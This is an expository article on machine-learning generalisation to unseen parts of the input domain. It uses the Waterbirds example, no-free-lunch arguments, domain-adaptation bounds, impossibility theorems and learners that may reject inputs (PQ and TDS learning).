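# Generalising to inputs outside the training domain: when extrapolation is possible and what structure it requires

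## What does it mean for part of the input domain to be unseen?

In supervised machine learning, a program receives example inputs with their correct outputs, fits a function to them, and then applies that function to new inputs. Generalisation is success on the new inputs. Most of the theory concerns new inputs that come from the same source as the examples. Generalisation is harder when some new inputs come from a part of the domain that supplied no examples. For instance, a robot that has practised reaching for goals in one half of its workspace may be given a goal in the other half, or a model that has learned addition on short numbers may be given long ones. The examples alone do not determine the right answers for such inputs, so success also depends on what else is true of the problem and on which function the fitting procedure produces.

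### A table with one cell missing

A small image-classification problem supplies most of the vocabulary. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each picture shows a waterbird (a gull, say, or a mallard) or a landbird, in front of water or of forest, and the task is to name the bird type. In training, about 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and about 95 per cent of the landbirds on land, so the background is a tempting cue that sometimes misleads. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on making classifiers less dependent on such cues, lists the number of training pictures in each cell:

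| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

Suppose we remove the 56 waterbirds on land from the training data, as *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) does in its running example. The *input domain*, written Ω, is the set of all pictures on which someone may ask for a prediction, and it still has four cells. A *distribution* assigns probabilities to parts of the domain. The training distribution p produces the training examples, and the test distribution q produces the pictures on which the model has to perform. The *support* of a distribution is the part of the domain to which it gives positive probability. Here, the support of p contains three cells and the support of q contains all four.

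The *unseen region* is the part of the input domain that has positive probability under q but zero probability under p. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) writes it as a set U inside Ω with q(U) > 0 and p(U) = 0. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the learner has fitted everything outside U perfectly, so any remaining error is on U. This rules out a shortage of data or a weak model as the cause of that error.

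Zero probability is a stronger condition than absence from a particular sample. If waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of p, a sample of 100 pictures will contain none of them about 31 per cent of the time, but a large enough sample will almost certainly include some. If p gives that cell zero probability, collecting more pictures from p will not produce any examples of it.

The *target function* f assigns to each picture its true bird type. The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions from which the learner chooses, for instance all the functions that a given neural network can compute. A loss ℓ scores each prediction, say 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the *risk* of a predictor h under a distribution D is its expected loss:

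R(h; D) = E over x drawn from D of ℓ(h(x), f(x)).

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the standard training method, chooses the h with the lowest average loss on the training data. The risk is a sum over cells, with each cell's error weighted by its probability. Under p the missing cell has weight zero, so a candidate function's predictions for waterbirds on land don't affect the quantity that ERM minimises.

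A little algebra makes the freedom explicit. Suppose the network can already read off both attributes. Write s = +1 for a waterbird's body and −1 for a landbird's, and b = +1 for water and −1 for land. The target function is then f = s. The product (1 + s)(1 − b) equals 4 for a waterbird on land and 0 in the other three cells, so every function of the form

s + Δ · (1 + s)(1 − b)

agrees with f on all the training pictures, whatever number Δ is. (Abbe and colleagues use the same construction for functions of many bits.) With Δ = 0 this is the correct rule. With Δ = −1/2 it becomes "waterbird only if the body is a waterbird's and the background is water", which is wrong on every picture in the missing cell. That cell holds 642 of the 5,794 test pictures, so the second rule has a training risk of zero and a test risk of 11 per cent, and further pictures from the three seen cells will never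 tell the two rules apart.

Functions that fit all the training data exactly are *interpolators*. A learner's *inductive bias* is the preference that makes it choose one interpolator over another. This bias can come from the hypothesis class. If the class contained only sums of a body term and a background term, the correct rule would be the only interpolator in it. The bias can also come from the training procedure, which usually determines the choice in a large neural network.

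Mahajan and colleagues tested this deletion on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained by ERM. The network classified 62.3 per cent of the pictures in its worst cell correctly when trained on all four cells, and 38.3 per cent when the waterbirds on land were removed. That is a large fall for the loss of 56 pictures, though some of it may come from worse training settings, because the researchers chose the settings using validation data that also lacked the cell. Since 38.3 per cent is the figure for the worst cell, the network must still have classified at least that share of the waterbirds on land correctly without training on any.

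### The ladder of shifts

Netanyahu and colleagues distinguish several relations between p and q. We can draw them on a line or a square, with dots for training points and crosses for test points.

When training inputs (dots) and test inputs (crosses) are scattered in the same way along a segment from 0 to 1, the test distribution q equals the training distribution p. With enough dots, every cross has dots around it, so the only difficulty is that the number of dots is finite.

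**Same support, different frequencies.** The dots crowd towards 0 and the crosses towards 1, but both cover the segment. The *density ratio* q(x)/p(x) measures how many times more likely an input is at test time than in training. If it never exceeds a constant κ, then for every predictor h

R(h; q) = ∫ ℓ · (q/p) · p dx ≤ κ · R(h; p),

so low risk in training carries over, at worst κ times larger. The full Waterbirds dataset, with nothing deleted, belongs here. Its test set divides each bird type equally between the two backgrounds. Waterbirds on land go from 1.2 per cent of the pictures to 11.1 per cent, a ratio of about 9.5, and landbirds on water have the highest ratio, about 10.1. A classifier with a risk of 1 per cent under p therefore has a risk of at most about 10 per cent under q.

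This guarantee barely constrains the error in any single rare cell. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model reached 97.3 per cent average accuracy but only 60.0 per cent in the worst cell, because a cell with 1.2 per cent of the weight can fail 40 per cent of the time and add only half a point to the average error. When they minimised the loss of the worst cell instead of the average loss, with a strong penalty on large network weights, worst-cell accuracy rose to 84.6 per cent. This method needs examples to weight, so it can help with a cell of 56 pictures but not with an empty one.

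In an intermediate case, the supports coincide but the ratio q/p is unbounded. If p has density 2x on the segment and q is uniform, the ratio is 1/(2x), which grows without limit near 0. Samples from p become sparse there, although every interval still has positive probability.

A test input is **out of combination** when each of its component values occurs in training, but never together. Picture a square with one input component on each axis. The training inputs, drawn as dots, fill three quarters of the square in an L shape, and some test inputs, drawn as crosses, fall in the empty quarter. Each of these crosses has dots directly below it and directly to its left, so both of its coordinates occur in training. Formally, the support of each component of q lies within the support of the same component of p, but the joint support of q does not lie within the joint support of p. Test inputs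 of this kind are limited to the *Cartesian product*, the set of all combinations of component values that each occur at least once in training. The bird table with its missing cell is a discrete example, and its Cartesian product is the whole table.

**Out of support in general.** The dots lie between 0 and 1, and the crosses lie between 1 and 2. On the square, the crosses lie beyond the dots along both axes. In the bird example, a photograph taken on snow would be out of support, because no training picture has that background.

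The order runs from easy to hard, but Netanyahu and colleagues point out that without further assumptions a combination shift may be just as hard as any other out-of-support shift. The free number Δ above shows why. In a combination shift, the training data contain each component, such as waterbirds and land, so an assumption about how they combine can draw on examples of both. Whether a shift counts as a combination shift also depends on how one splits the input into components. If the axes of the square are turned by 45 degrees, some of the crosses in the empty quarter fall outside the range of the dots along one of the new axes.

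### What changes and what stays fixed

All these shifts change which inputs occur but not the target function. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, and it is the default assumption from here on. In other cases, the input-output relation itself changes. If ornithologists reclassified gulls from waterbirds to landbirds, the same photograph would need a different label, and a model could fail on pictures it had fitted perfectly.

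In their work on missing cells, Mahajan and colleagues make an assumption similar to covariate shift. They assume that the distribution of pictures within each cell stays the same while the proportions of the cells change. This is equivalent to covariate shift if the bird can be identified with certainty from every picture. It is not equivalent if some pictures are blurred, because the probability that a dim shape in a forest is a waterbird depends on how common waterbirds are in forests, which has changed.

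Assuming covariate shift means assuming that one target function applies across the whole domain. We cannot use the training data to check this assumption in the unseen region, because no training pairs come from there.

### Two meanings of extrapolation

So far, extrapolation has meant predicting outside the support. It can also mean predicting outside the *convex hull* of the training inputs, in which case interpolation means predicting inside the hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For dots on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

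Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, divides the region outside the convex hull into two parts. If the weights may also be negative or larger than 1, the averages fill the *affine hull*, which is the whole line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that runs through the data. Ord calls prediction "extrapolation" when the point is in the affine hull but outside the convex hull, and "hyperpolation" when it is outside the affine hull. If the four bird cells are the corners of a square, the three seen corners form a triangle. The missing corner lies outside the triangle but in the same plane, so predicting there is extrapolation in Ord's sense too. If every training picture had shown water, the data would lie along one edge of the square, and predicting for a picture on land would be hyperpolation.

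A point can be in either the hull or the support without being in the other. If the dots lie between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, the gap between 1 and 2 is inside the hull but outside the support. On the square with the L of dots, half of the empty quarter is inside the hull. *Everything all at once* (2025), a paper on mixtures of environmental exposures such as pesticides, notes that regions inside the hull may have little or no support in the observed data.

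The opposite mismatch, where test points lie inside the support but outside the hull, is normal in high dimensions, as *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues. A point lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training point in some direction, and a high-dimensional space has many directions. The paper cites a theorem of Bárány and Füredi on N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. The theorem describes a limit, but to give a sense of scale, the threshold at d = 100 is about 11 trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already reached the same conclusion from the fact that the volume of high-dimensional shapes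 concentrates near their boundary.

Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers a pretrained network uses to describe each picture and kept a random subset of them. With 10 numbers, 90 per cent of the test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, fell inside the hull of the training pictures. The share dropped to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30. Data that lie on a thin curve are not exempt, because the chance of falling inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. The researchers concluded that models which perform very well are nearly always extrapolating in the geometric sense, and that hull membership is therefore a poor indicator of generalisation.

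Ordinary test points need not be as hard as an unseen region. Risk is defined without reference to a hull, so when test pictures come from p, the average loss on a held-out sample from p estimates the risk, and a larger sample gives a better estimate wherever its points lie. The training distribution supplies no such sample for an unseen region.

Ordinary test points also tend to have training points near them. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the 128 activities in the last hidden layer of small image classifiers through a narrow bottleneck and fed the reconstruction back into the classifier. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve its accuracy, and most test points lay inside the training hull in that compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can make points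 falsely appear to lie inside the hull. They took the corners of a hypercube, none of which lies in the hull of the rest, and standard methods for drawing such data in two dimensions made many of them look like interior points. The preserved accuracy partly addresses this concern because it shows that the bottleneck kept what the classifier needed. More importantly here, Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training points tracked accuracy better than hull membership did, whichever space was used. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which also puts every test image outside the hull, likewise describes the extrapolation as limited in extent, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) interprets much of it as interpolation along the curved surface on which the data lie.

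Whether a point is inside the hull also depends on the coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot gives the example of two neurons that respond to a position on a line. Positions between two training positions are inside the hull on the line, but outside it when the two neurons' activities are used as coordinates. The support doesn't have this problem, because unseen regions remain unseen under any one-to-one change of coordinates.

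*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows the difference within a single network trained to classify handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The network's features, in this case the sensitivities of its output to each of its weights, came to separate those five classes cleanly, while the digits 5 to 9 stayed mixed together. By the argument from dimension, a new 3 and a new 8 are both almost certain to lie outside the hull of the training images, but only the 8 comes from an unseen region. This is a severe test because the 8 also belongs to a class for which the network had no label, whereas a waterbird on land belongs to a class that appeared in training.

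## What can be guaranteed from the two distributions alone?

Suppose a learner has unlimited labelled examples from p and unlimited unlabelled inputs from q, so that it effectively knows both distributions. Small samples are then no longer a problem, but the unseen region U still is, and a short argument gives a lower bound on the error there.

### Two targets, one training set

Take a task with two labels. Let f₀ and f₁ be target functions that agree everywhere outside U and disagree at every point inside it. Training inputs never fall in U, so both targets produce the same training data, and the test inputs come without labels. The learner therefore outputs the same predictor h whichever target is the true one. At each point of U, h is right for one target and wrong for the other, so

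R(h; q, f₀) + R(h; q, f₁) ≥ q(U),

where the last entry in each bracket is the target. The average of the two risks is at least q(U)/2. In the Waterbirds example without waterbirds on land, q(U) is 11.1 per cent and the floor is about 5.5 per cent. A learner that is right everywhere else and tosses a coin inside U has exactly this expected risk under both targets, so the floor cannot be raised.

The lower bound on risk is higher for other kinds of output. With k labels, we can choose k targets that all differ at every point of U. The predictor is right for at most one of them at each point, so its risk averaged over the k targets is at least (1 − 1/k) · q(U). If the output is a number and the loss is squared error, the average risk over two targets that differ by Δ on U is at least q(U) · Δ²/4, and the data place no limit on Δ.

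The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a version of this problem in 1946. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates it by calling a thing "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030 and blue thereafter. All our evidence that emeralds are green is equally evidence that they are grue, yet the two hypotheses disagree about every emerald after that date. Goodman answered the objection that "grue" is needlessly complicated by arguing that this depends on the language. If "bleen" means blue until 2030 and green thereafter, then people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would find "green" the complicated one, since they would define it as grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle shows that learning by induction requires distinguishing predicates that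 we may project onto new cases from those that we may not.

Aaronson and colleagues give a machine-learning version. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures whose top-left pixel is always red, but at test time that pixel is yellow. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and y be 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one. The rule x and the rule x ⊕ y (which is 1 when exactly one of x and y is 1) fit the training data equally well, but the second rule swaps the two labels when the pixel is yellow. A neural network can represent both rules about equally easily.

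Nobody seriously expects a real network to fail in this way. The two-function argument limits what anyone can guarantee from the data, but it doesn't determine what a particular learner will do. A guarantee requires a reason to exclude one of the two functions. Aaronson and colleagues use sparsity to exclude x ⊕ y, because x depends on fewer features.

### Averaging over every possible target

David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem* extends the argument from two targets to all possible targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, so there are eight kinds. The task is to predict which kinds are tasty. Suppose the training data cover six kinds. Four targets fit these data, one for each way of labelling the other two kinds. Whatever a learner predicts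 for those two, it makes no errors under one target, one error under two targets and two errors under the fourth. Averaged over the four targets, every learner's error rate on the unseen kinds is therefore 1/2.

The general theorem concerns *off-training-set error*, the expected error on inputs that do not occur in the training sample. For a task with two labels, the uniform average of this error over all targets is 1/2 for every learning algorithm. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), Wolpert concluded that for any two algorithms, loosely speaking, as many targets favour the first as the second. This holds even when comparing cross-validation, which picks the method with the lowest error on held-out data, with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method with the highest. Wolpert later explained in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*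 (2020) that the error is restricted to new inputs because a learner's ability to reproduce its training set is typically not of interest and can make the results misleading.

The weak point is the uniform average. If all labellings of the domain are equally likely, the labels of different inputs are independent, and no label is evidence about any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore regard the uniform distribution as an explicit assumption that learning is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) adds an argument from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence. Almost all sequences of a given length have nearly the maximum complexity, so the uniform average is almost entirely over targets without any pattern. The paper argues that such targets are very rare in practice and that real problems share a structure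 that suits the inductive biases of neural networks.

This is a good reply to the theorem but a weaker one to the two-function argument, which doesn't average over all functions. It needs only two candidate functions that nobody can rule out in advance, and both may be simple. For example, "the body is a waterbird's" and "the body is a waterbird's and the background is water" are both short rules. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude more modestly from no free lunch that no algorithm that uses data alone is good for every problem. Standard methods such as ERM also take a hypothesis class as input, and we can judge them by their performance relative to that class. All the guarantees below are relative in this sense.

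### What a bounded density ratio buys

Inside the support of p, limiting the hypothesis class is enough to guarantee generalisation. The usual measure of a class's size is its *VC dimension* d, the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way. If the class contains the target function, roughly d/ε examples, up to a logarithmic factor, ensure with high probability that every function in the class that fits them has risk at most ε under p.

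This guarantee extends to q if the density ratio is at most κ. By the earlier bound, the learner can keep its risk on q to at most ε by reaching a training risk of ε/κ. This takes roughly κ times as many examples, or about ten times as many for the full Waterbirds dataset.

Aaronson and colleagues prove a version with a weaker condition. They define the *weight ratio* ρ(ε) as the smallest value (strictly, the infimum) of p(E)/q(E) over all events E with q(E) ≥ ε. If a predictor's test risk is at least ε, the event that it errs has a training probability of at least ε · ρ(ε), so a sample large enough to detect errors of that frequency will expose it. This takes about 1/ρ(ε) times as many examples as it would without a shift. The result covers the earlier case in which p has density 2x on the segment from 0 to 1 and q is uniform, where the density ratio is unbounded. In that case, the interval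 from 0 to ε has the lowest training probability, ε², of any event with test probability ε. So ρ(ε) = ε, and a test risk of 1 per cent takes about a hundred times as many examples.

Neither condition helps on U. If q(U) ≥ ε, we can take E = U, which gives ρ(ε) = 0, and no sample is large enough. If q(U) is below ε, the theorem can still apply, but only because its error allowance is large enough for a predictor to be wrong throughout U. The simplest bound has the same character. If the density ratio is at most κ outside U, then

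R(h; q) ≤ κ · R(h; p) + q(U).

The second term is twice the lower bound from the two-function argument. Predicting by coin toss inside U halves the term, which then matches the bound. So without an assumption about the target function, the two distributions cannot guarantee better than chance accuracy on U.

### A distance that depends on the hypothesis class

In *domain adaptation*, the learner has labelled examples from p, called the source domain, and unlabelled inputs from q, called the target domain. In 2006 Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proposed comparing p and q only on sets that the hypothesis class H can pick out. Their *A-distance* is

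d_H(p, q) = 2 · max over h in H of |p(h = 1) − q(h = 1)|,

where p(h = 1) is the probability under p that h outputs 1. It runs from 0 to 2. Their second quantity is the *joint error* λ, the smallest value of R(h; p) + R(h; q) that any single function in H achieves. It is small if one function in the class does well on both distributions. Leaving out a term for the finite sample, their theorem is that every h in H satisfies

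R(h; q) ≤ R(h; p) + d_H(p, q) + λ.

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the function that achieves λ.

1. If h errs on an input, then either h* errs there too or h and h* disagree, so R(h; q) ≤ R(h*; q) + q(h ≠ h*).
2. Moving from q to p changes the probability of disagreement by at most the distance, so q(h ≠ h*) ≤ p(h ≠ h*) + d_H(p, q).
3. If h and h* disagree on a training input, one of them errs, so p(h ≠ h*) ≤ R(h; p) + R(h*; p).

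Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, because the two risks of h* add up to λ.

The second step has a gap. The set on which two functions in H disagree need not be a set on which a single function in H outputs 1, so d_H may not cover it. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, take the maximum over disagreement sets instead. They write the resulting distance d_HΔH, and the bound becomes

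R(h; q) ≤ R(h; p) + ½ · d_HΔH(p, q) + λ.

This later form, published in 2010, also allows the labelling rule to differ between the two domains, and any such difference enters through λ.

The total variation distance, a maximum over all events, also gives a valid bound, but nobody can estimate it reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For a class of finite VC dimension, one can estimate the restricted distance from unlabelled samples alone by training a classifier from the class to tell training inputs from test inputs. If the best such classifier has error e, the A-distance is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it separates the samples perfectly.

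Unlike the density-ratio bounds, this one can be informative on an unseen region, because p and q can have disjoint supports and still look alike to every function in H. It does not contradict the two-function argument. Applying it to f₀ and f₁ in turn, with joint errors λ₀ and λ₁, and adding the results gives

q(U) ≤ 2R(h; p) + d_HΔH(p, q) + λ₀ + λ₁.

If the training risk and the distance are both near zero, λ₀ and λ₁ cannot both be small. Assuming a small λ therefore rules out one of the two targets.

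### From financial news to medical abstracts

Ben-David and colleagues tested the 2006 theory on part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The labelled text came from the Wall Street Journal and the test text from MEDLINE, a database of biomedical abstracts. They estimated the A-distance from 500,000 unlabelled words from each source.

They compared three ways of representing a word in its context. The identity representation keeps all of the roughly 3 million original yes-or-no features. A random projection compresses them to 200 numbers using randomly drawn weights. *Structural correspondence learning* (SCL) also compresses them, but first picks out "pivot" features that are frequent in both kinds of text. It then describes every other feature by how often it occurs with each pivot, so a medical word and a financial word used in similar ways get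 similar descriptions.

| Representation | Training loss | A-distance | Error on MEDLINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| SCL | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

With the identity representation, an A-distance of 1.796 means that a linear classifier could tell which source a word came from with an error of about 5 per cent. With random projection and SCL, its error was about 44 or 45 per cent, close to guessing. These two representations have almost the same distance but very different tagging errors, because random projection also discarded information the tagger needed. SCL did well on both measures and had the lowest error.

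The bound is a poor numerical guarantee here. For the identity representation, the first two terms add up to 1.799, but an error rate cannot exceed 1, and the actual error was 0.253. The sum is lower for random projection (0.477) than for identity, even though random projection's tagging error was more than twice as high. Some of the discrepancy comes from the measurements. The training loss only approximates the training error, and a linear classifier trained by an approximate method can underestimate the true distance, so the researchers did not present these sums as valid upper bounds. The table is better evidence for the trade-off between the two terms than for the size of either.

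### An unmeasurable term and an irrelevant pixel

The table omits the third term, λ, which involves the test risk and so generally cannot be estimated without test labels. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that one can construct targets with a large λ, but believed that such cases do not arise in realistic problems when the hypothesis class is rich enough. That is plausible for parts of speech, since a word that is a noun in a financial report is usually also a noun in a medical abstract. But unlabelled data cannot test this belief, because it concerns the target function.

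Conversely, the distance can be large when nothing seems wrong. In the cats and dogs example, the top-left pixel is red in all training pictures and yellow in all test pictures. If H contains both x and x ⊕ y, those two rules disagree exactly when the pixel is yellow, so d_HΔH takes its maximum value of 2. Rule x has zero training risk and λ is also zero, but the bound only limits the test risk to 1. Aaronson and colleagues conclude that requiring a small distance is too strong a condition, and that it is almost never met in the cases that matter in practice.

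Yet the bound cannot be tighter for this class, because it holds for every function in H, including x ⊕ y, which has zero training risk and a test risk of 1. The bound does not depend on which of the two rules the learner prefers. A better guarantee for the cats and dogs has to use that preference or exclude x ⊕ y from the class.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes a different kind of slack, which appears when no function in the class fits the training labels perfectly. The standard bound then includes the training error of h on top of λ, although λ already contains the training error of h*. Stavropoulos defines the *shift multiaccuracy error* of h as

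S(h) = max over f in H of [q(h ≠ f) − R(f; p)].

S(h) is small if h disagrees with each f on the test inputs hardly more often than f errs in training. Taking f = h* gives q(h ≠ h*) ≤ S(h) + R(h*; p). Adding R(h*; q) to both sides yields R(h; q) ≤ S(h) + λ, with no separate term for the training error of h. Since S(h) involves no test labels, a learner can minimise it directly. This bound is tighter when labels are noisy, but not for a problem like Waterbirds without a cell, where the class contains the target and λ is zero. The λ term remains in either case.

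### Which assumptions are enough together?

The bound assumes a small distance and a small λ. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift, the assumption that one labelling rule applies to both distributions, cannot replace either assumption, whatever algorithm the learner uses.

Their first construction combines a small distance with covariate shift. The inputs lie on a fine grid along a line, with training inputs at the odd positions and test inputs at the even positions. H is the class of thresholds, functions that output 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and every interval contains nearly the same fraction of the training points as of the test points, so the distance is close to zero. All training labels are 0. The test labels may be all 0 or all 1, and covariate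 shift holds either way because no point occurs in both distributions. A learner cannot tell which case it is in, so for any learner, one of the two cases leads to a test error of at least 1/2 with a probability of at least 1/2. When the test labels are all 1, λ is close to 1, as the 2006 bound requires.

The second construction keeps λ small but not the distance between the two distributions. The training inputs are spread over the segment from 0 to 1, with labels of 1 up to 0.97, 0 from there to 0.99, and 1 after that. All test inputs lie between 0.99 and 1, where training and test inputs again alternate on a fine grid. If the test labels are all 1, the function that always outputs 1 has a joint error of about 0.02. If they are all 0, a threshold at 0.97 has a joint error of about 0.01. λ is therefore small in both cases, but the learner still cannot tell them apart.

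The same construction shows how *reweighting*, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs, can make predictions worse. When the density ratio is bounded and known, weighting each example by it makes the average training loss an unbiased estimate of the test risk. Here, reweighting puts nearly all the weight on the last stretch, where the training labels are 1, so the learner predicts 1 for the test inputs. Plain ERM selects the threshold at 0.97, which has the lower training error, and predicts 0. If the test labels are 1, reweighting is almost perfect and ERM is wrong every time. If they are 0, the results are reversed. The available data are the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to determine whether reweighting will help.

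Ben-David and colleagues point out that the phenomenon in their worked examples would persist if every excluded point had a tiny probability, so it does not depend on supports that never overlap. A sample of realistic size would still contain hardly any labelled examples of those points. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the total number of examples required grows without limit as the domain grows, even under very strong assumptions about how p and q are related and with a small class that contains the target. It also describes settings in which most of these examples can be unlabelled test inputs, which are often much cheaper to obtain.

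Many methods since 2006 try to make the distance small by training a network to compute features whose distribution is the same for training and test inputs, while keeping the training error low. These methods target the two measurable terms of the bound, but Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, use an example with inputs on a line to show how this approach can fail. Training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A single rule, "1 between −1/2 and 3/2", is correct for both, so λ = 0.

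Now let the feature be x + 1 for negative inputs and x − 1 for positive ones. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1 and match perfectly. But the label 1 belongs to the upper half in training and the lower half at test time. At each point, any predictor that uses this feature is right about one domain and wrong about the other, so its two error rates add up to 1. If it learns the training labels perfectly, it gets every test label wrong. The alignment reduced the distance to 0 but raised λ from 0 to 1, and a researcher without test labels would see only the fall in distance.

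Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the combined error in the two domains when the labels have different frequencies in each. In a simple version of the argument, the features have the same distribution in both domains, so any predictor that uses them outputs 1 equally often in both. If the true frequency of label 1 is 20 per cent in training and 50 per cent at test time, the two error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points.

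### Guarantees for a learner that may refuse

All these impossibility results assume that the learner has to predict on every input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that requirement. Its learner outputs a predictor h and a set S of inputs, and it rejects any input outside S. Only wrong predictions on inputs in S count as errors. The target belongs to a known class, and the test inputs may come from any distribution, or from an adversary who knows h.

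A learner that rejects everything makes no errors, so a useful definition must also limit rejections. Limiting them on test inputs is impossible in general, because p and q may have nothing in common, so *PQ learning* limits them on training inputs. It requires that, with high probability, the error rate under q plus the rejection rate under p is at most ε. The rejection rate under q is then at most the rate under p plus the total variation distance between p and q (here on a scale from 0 to 1). This bound is at most ε when p = q, but it is at least 1, and so guarantees nothing, when the supports are disjoint.

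Suppose the target is 1 inside an unknown interval on a line and 0 outside it. If the training data include positive examples, the learner predicts 1 between the outermost of them. On each side, the interval could end anywhere between the outermost positive example and the nearest negative example beyond it, so the learner rejects both of these gaps. If all training examples are negative, the whole interval must lie in one of the gaps between them. The learner then rejects every gap that contains more than k test inputs and predicts 0 elsewhere, so it makes at most k errors. It needs the unlabelled test inputs to identify which gaps to reject.

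The general algorithm, Rejectron, closely follows the two-function argument. It finds a predictor h by ERM, then searches the class for a function c that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many test inputs. If there is one, the data give little reason to trust h over c, so the algorithm rejects all points on which they differ and searches again. For a class of VC dimension d, with m training examples and m test examples, the sum of the error and rejection rates is of order √(d/m), up to logarithmic factors. Without a shift it would be of order d/m. With d = 10 and m = 100,000, √(d/m) is 1 per cent and d/m is 0.01 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a matching lower bound, so the slower rate is unavoidable if the test inputs can be arbitrary.

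They also ran a small experiment on handwritten letters, training on lower-case letters and testing on a mixture of lower-case and capitals. One variant, which does not use the labels to select rejections, rejected mostly capitals and was accurate on the rest. The researchers warn against using the method where rejections would fall mainly on one group of people, for example when the training data lacks dark-skinned faces. Collecting better data is preferable in such cases.

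Rejectron relies on an ERM subroutine, and exact ERM is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) characterised the difficulty of PQ learning more exactly, but the characterisation still implied that some basic classes are probably out of reach when p is arbitrary. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, obtained efficient algorithms by changing two things. They assume that p has a convenient form, such as a Gaussian, and they let the learner reject the test set as a whole. Their definition of *TDS learning* has two conditions, each of which must hold with high probability:

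- If the learner accepts, its test error is at most ε.
- If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

One of their methods compares *moments*, the average values of products of a few input coordinates. If the moments of the test inputs differ noticeably from those of p, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The method works for targets that lie everywhere between two low-degree polynomials, one below and one above, whose mean squared gap is small under p. The squared gap is a polynomial, so if the moments match, its mean is also small under q. The learner may accept even if the test inputs lie on a set to which p gives zero probability, and the guarantee still holds because the target lies between the two polynomials there too.

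Such a test can require a lot of computation. For halfspaces (functions that output 1 on one side of a flat boundary) with Gaussian training inputs in n dimensions, the 2023 algorithm takes time n^O(log 1/ε) when some halfspace fits both domains perfectly. For convex sets, Klivans and colleagues proved that TDS learning takes time exponential in n, whereas ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly √n. When no function fits both domains perfectly, an error proportional to λ is unavoidable here too.

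Allowing a learner to refuse does not solve the problem of the red pixel. If the class contains x ⊕ y, Rejectron will find it and reject every test picture, because they all have a yellow pixel. A moment test that includes the pixel will reject the test set because the pixel's average has changed. Both responses are safe, but they refuse a case that an ordinary network would probably handle well.

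Later work has mostly concerned how fast such learners can be. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for several classes with well-behaved training distributions. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, extended this to DNF formulas (rules of the form "this and this, or that and that") on uniformly random bits. For a formula with s terms on n bits, the running time fell from about n^√s to n^O(log² s), close to what ordinary learning takes. Their algorithm compares training and test inputs that have the same predicted label, looks for polynomials that are much larger on the test inputs, and rejects the points responsible.

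Stavropoulos's multiaccuracy benchmark leads to a stricter version of TDS learning. For halfspaces with Gaussian inputs, any algorithm that works with averages over the data, as many standard methods do, needs at least n^Ω(1/ε) time for this version, where ε is the permitted excess error. Halving ε doubles the exponent in this lower bound.

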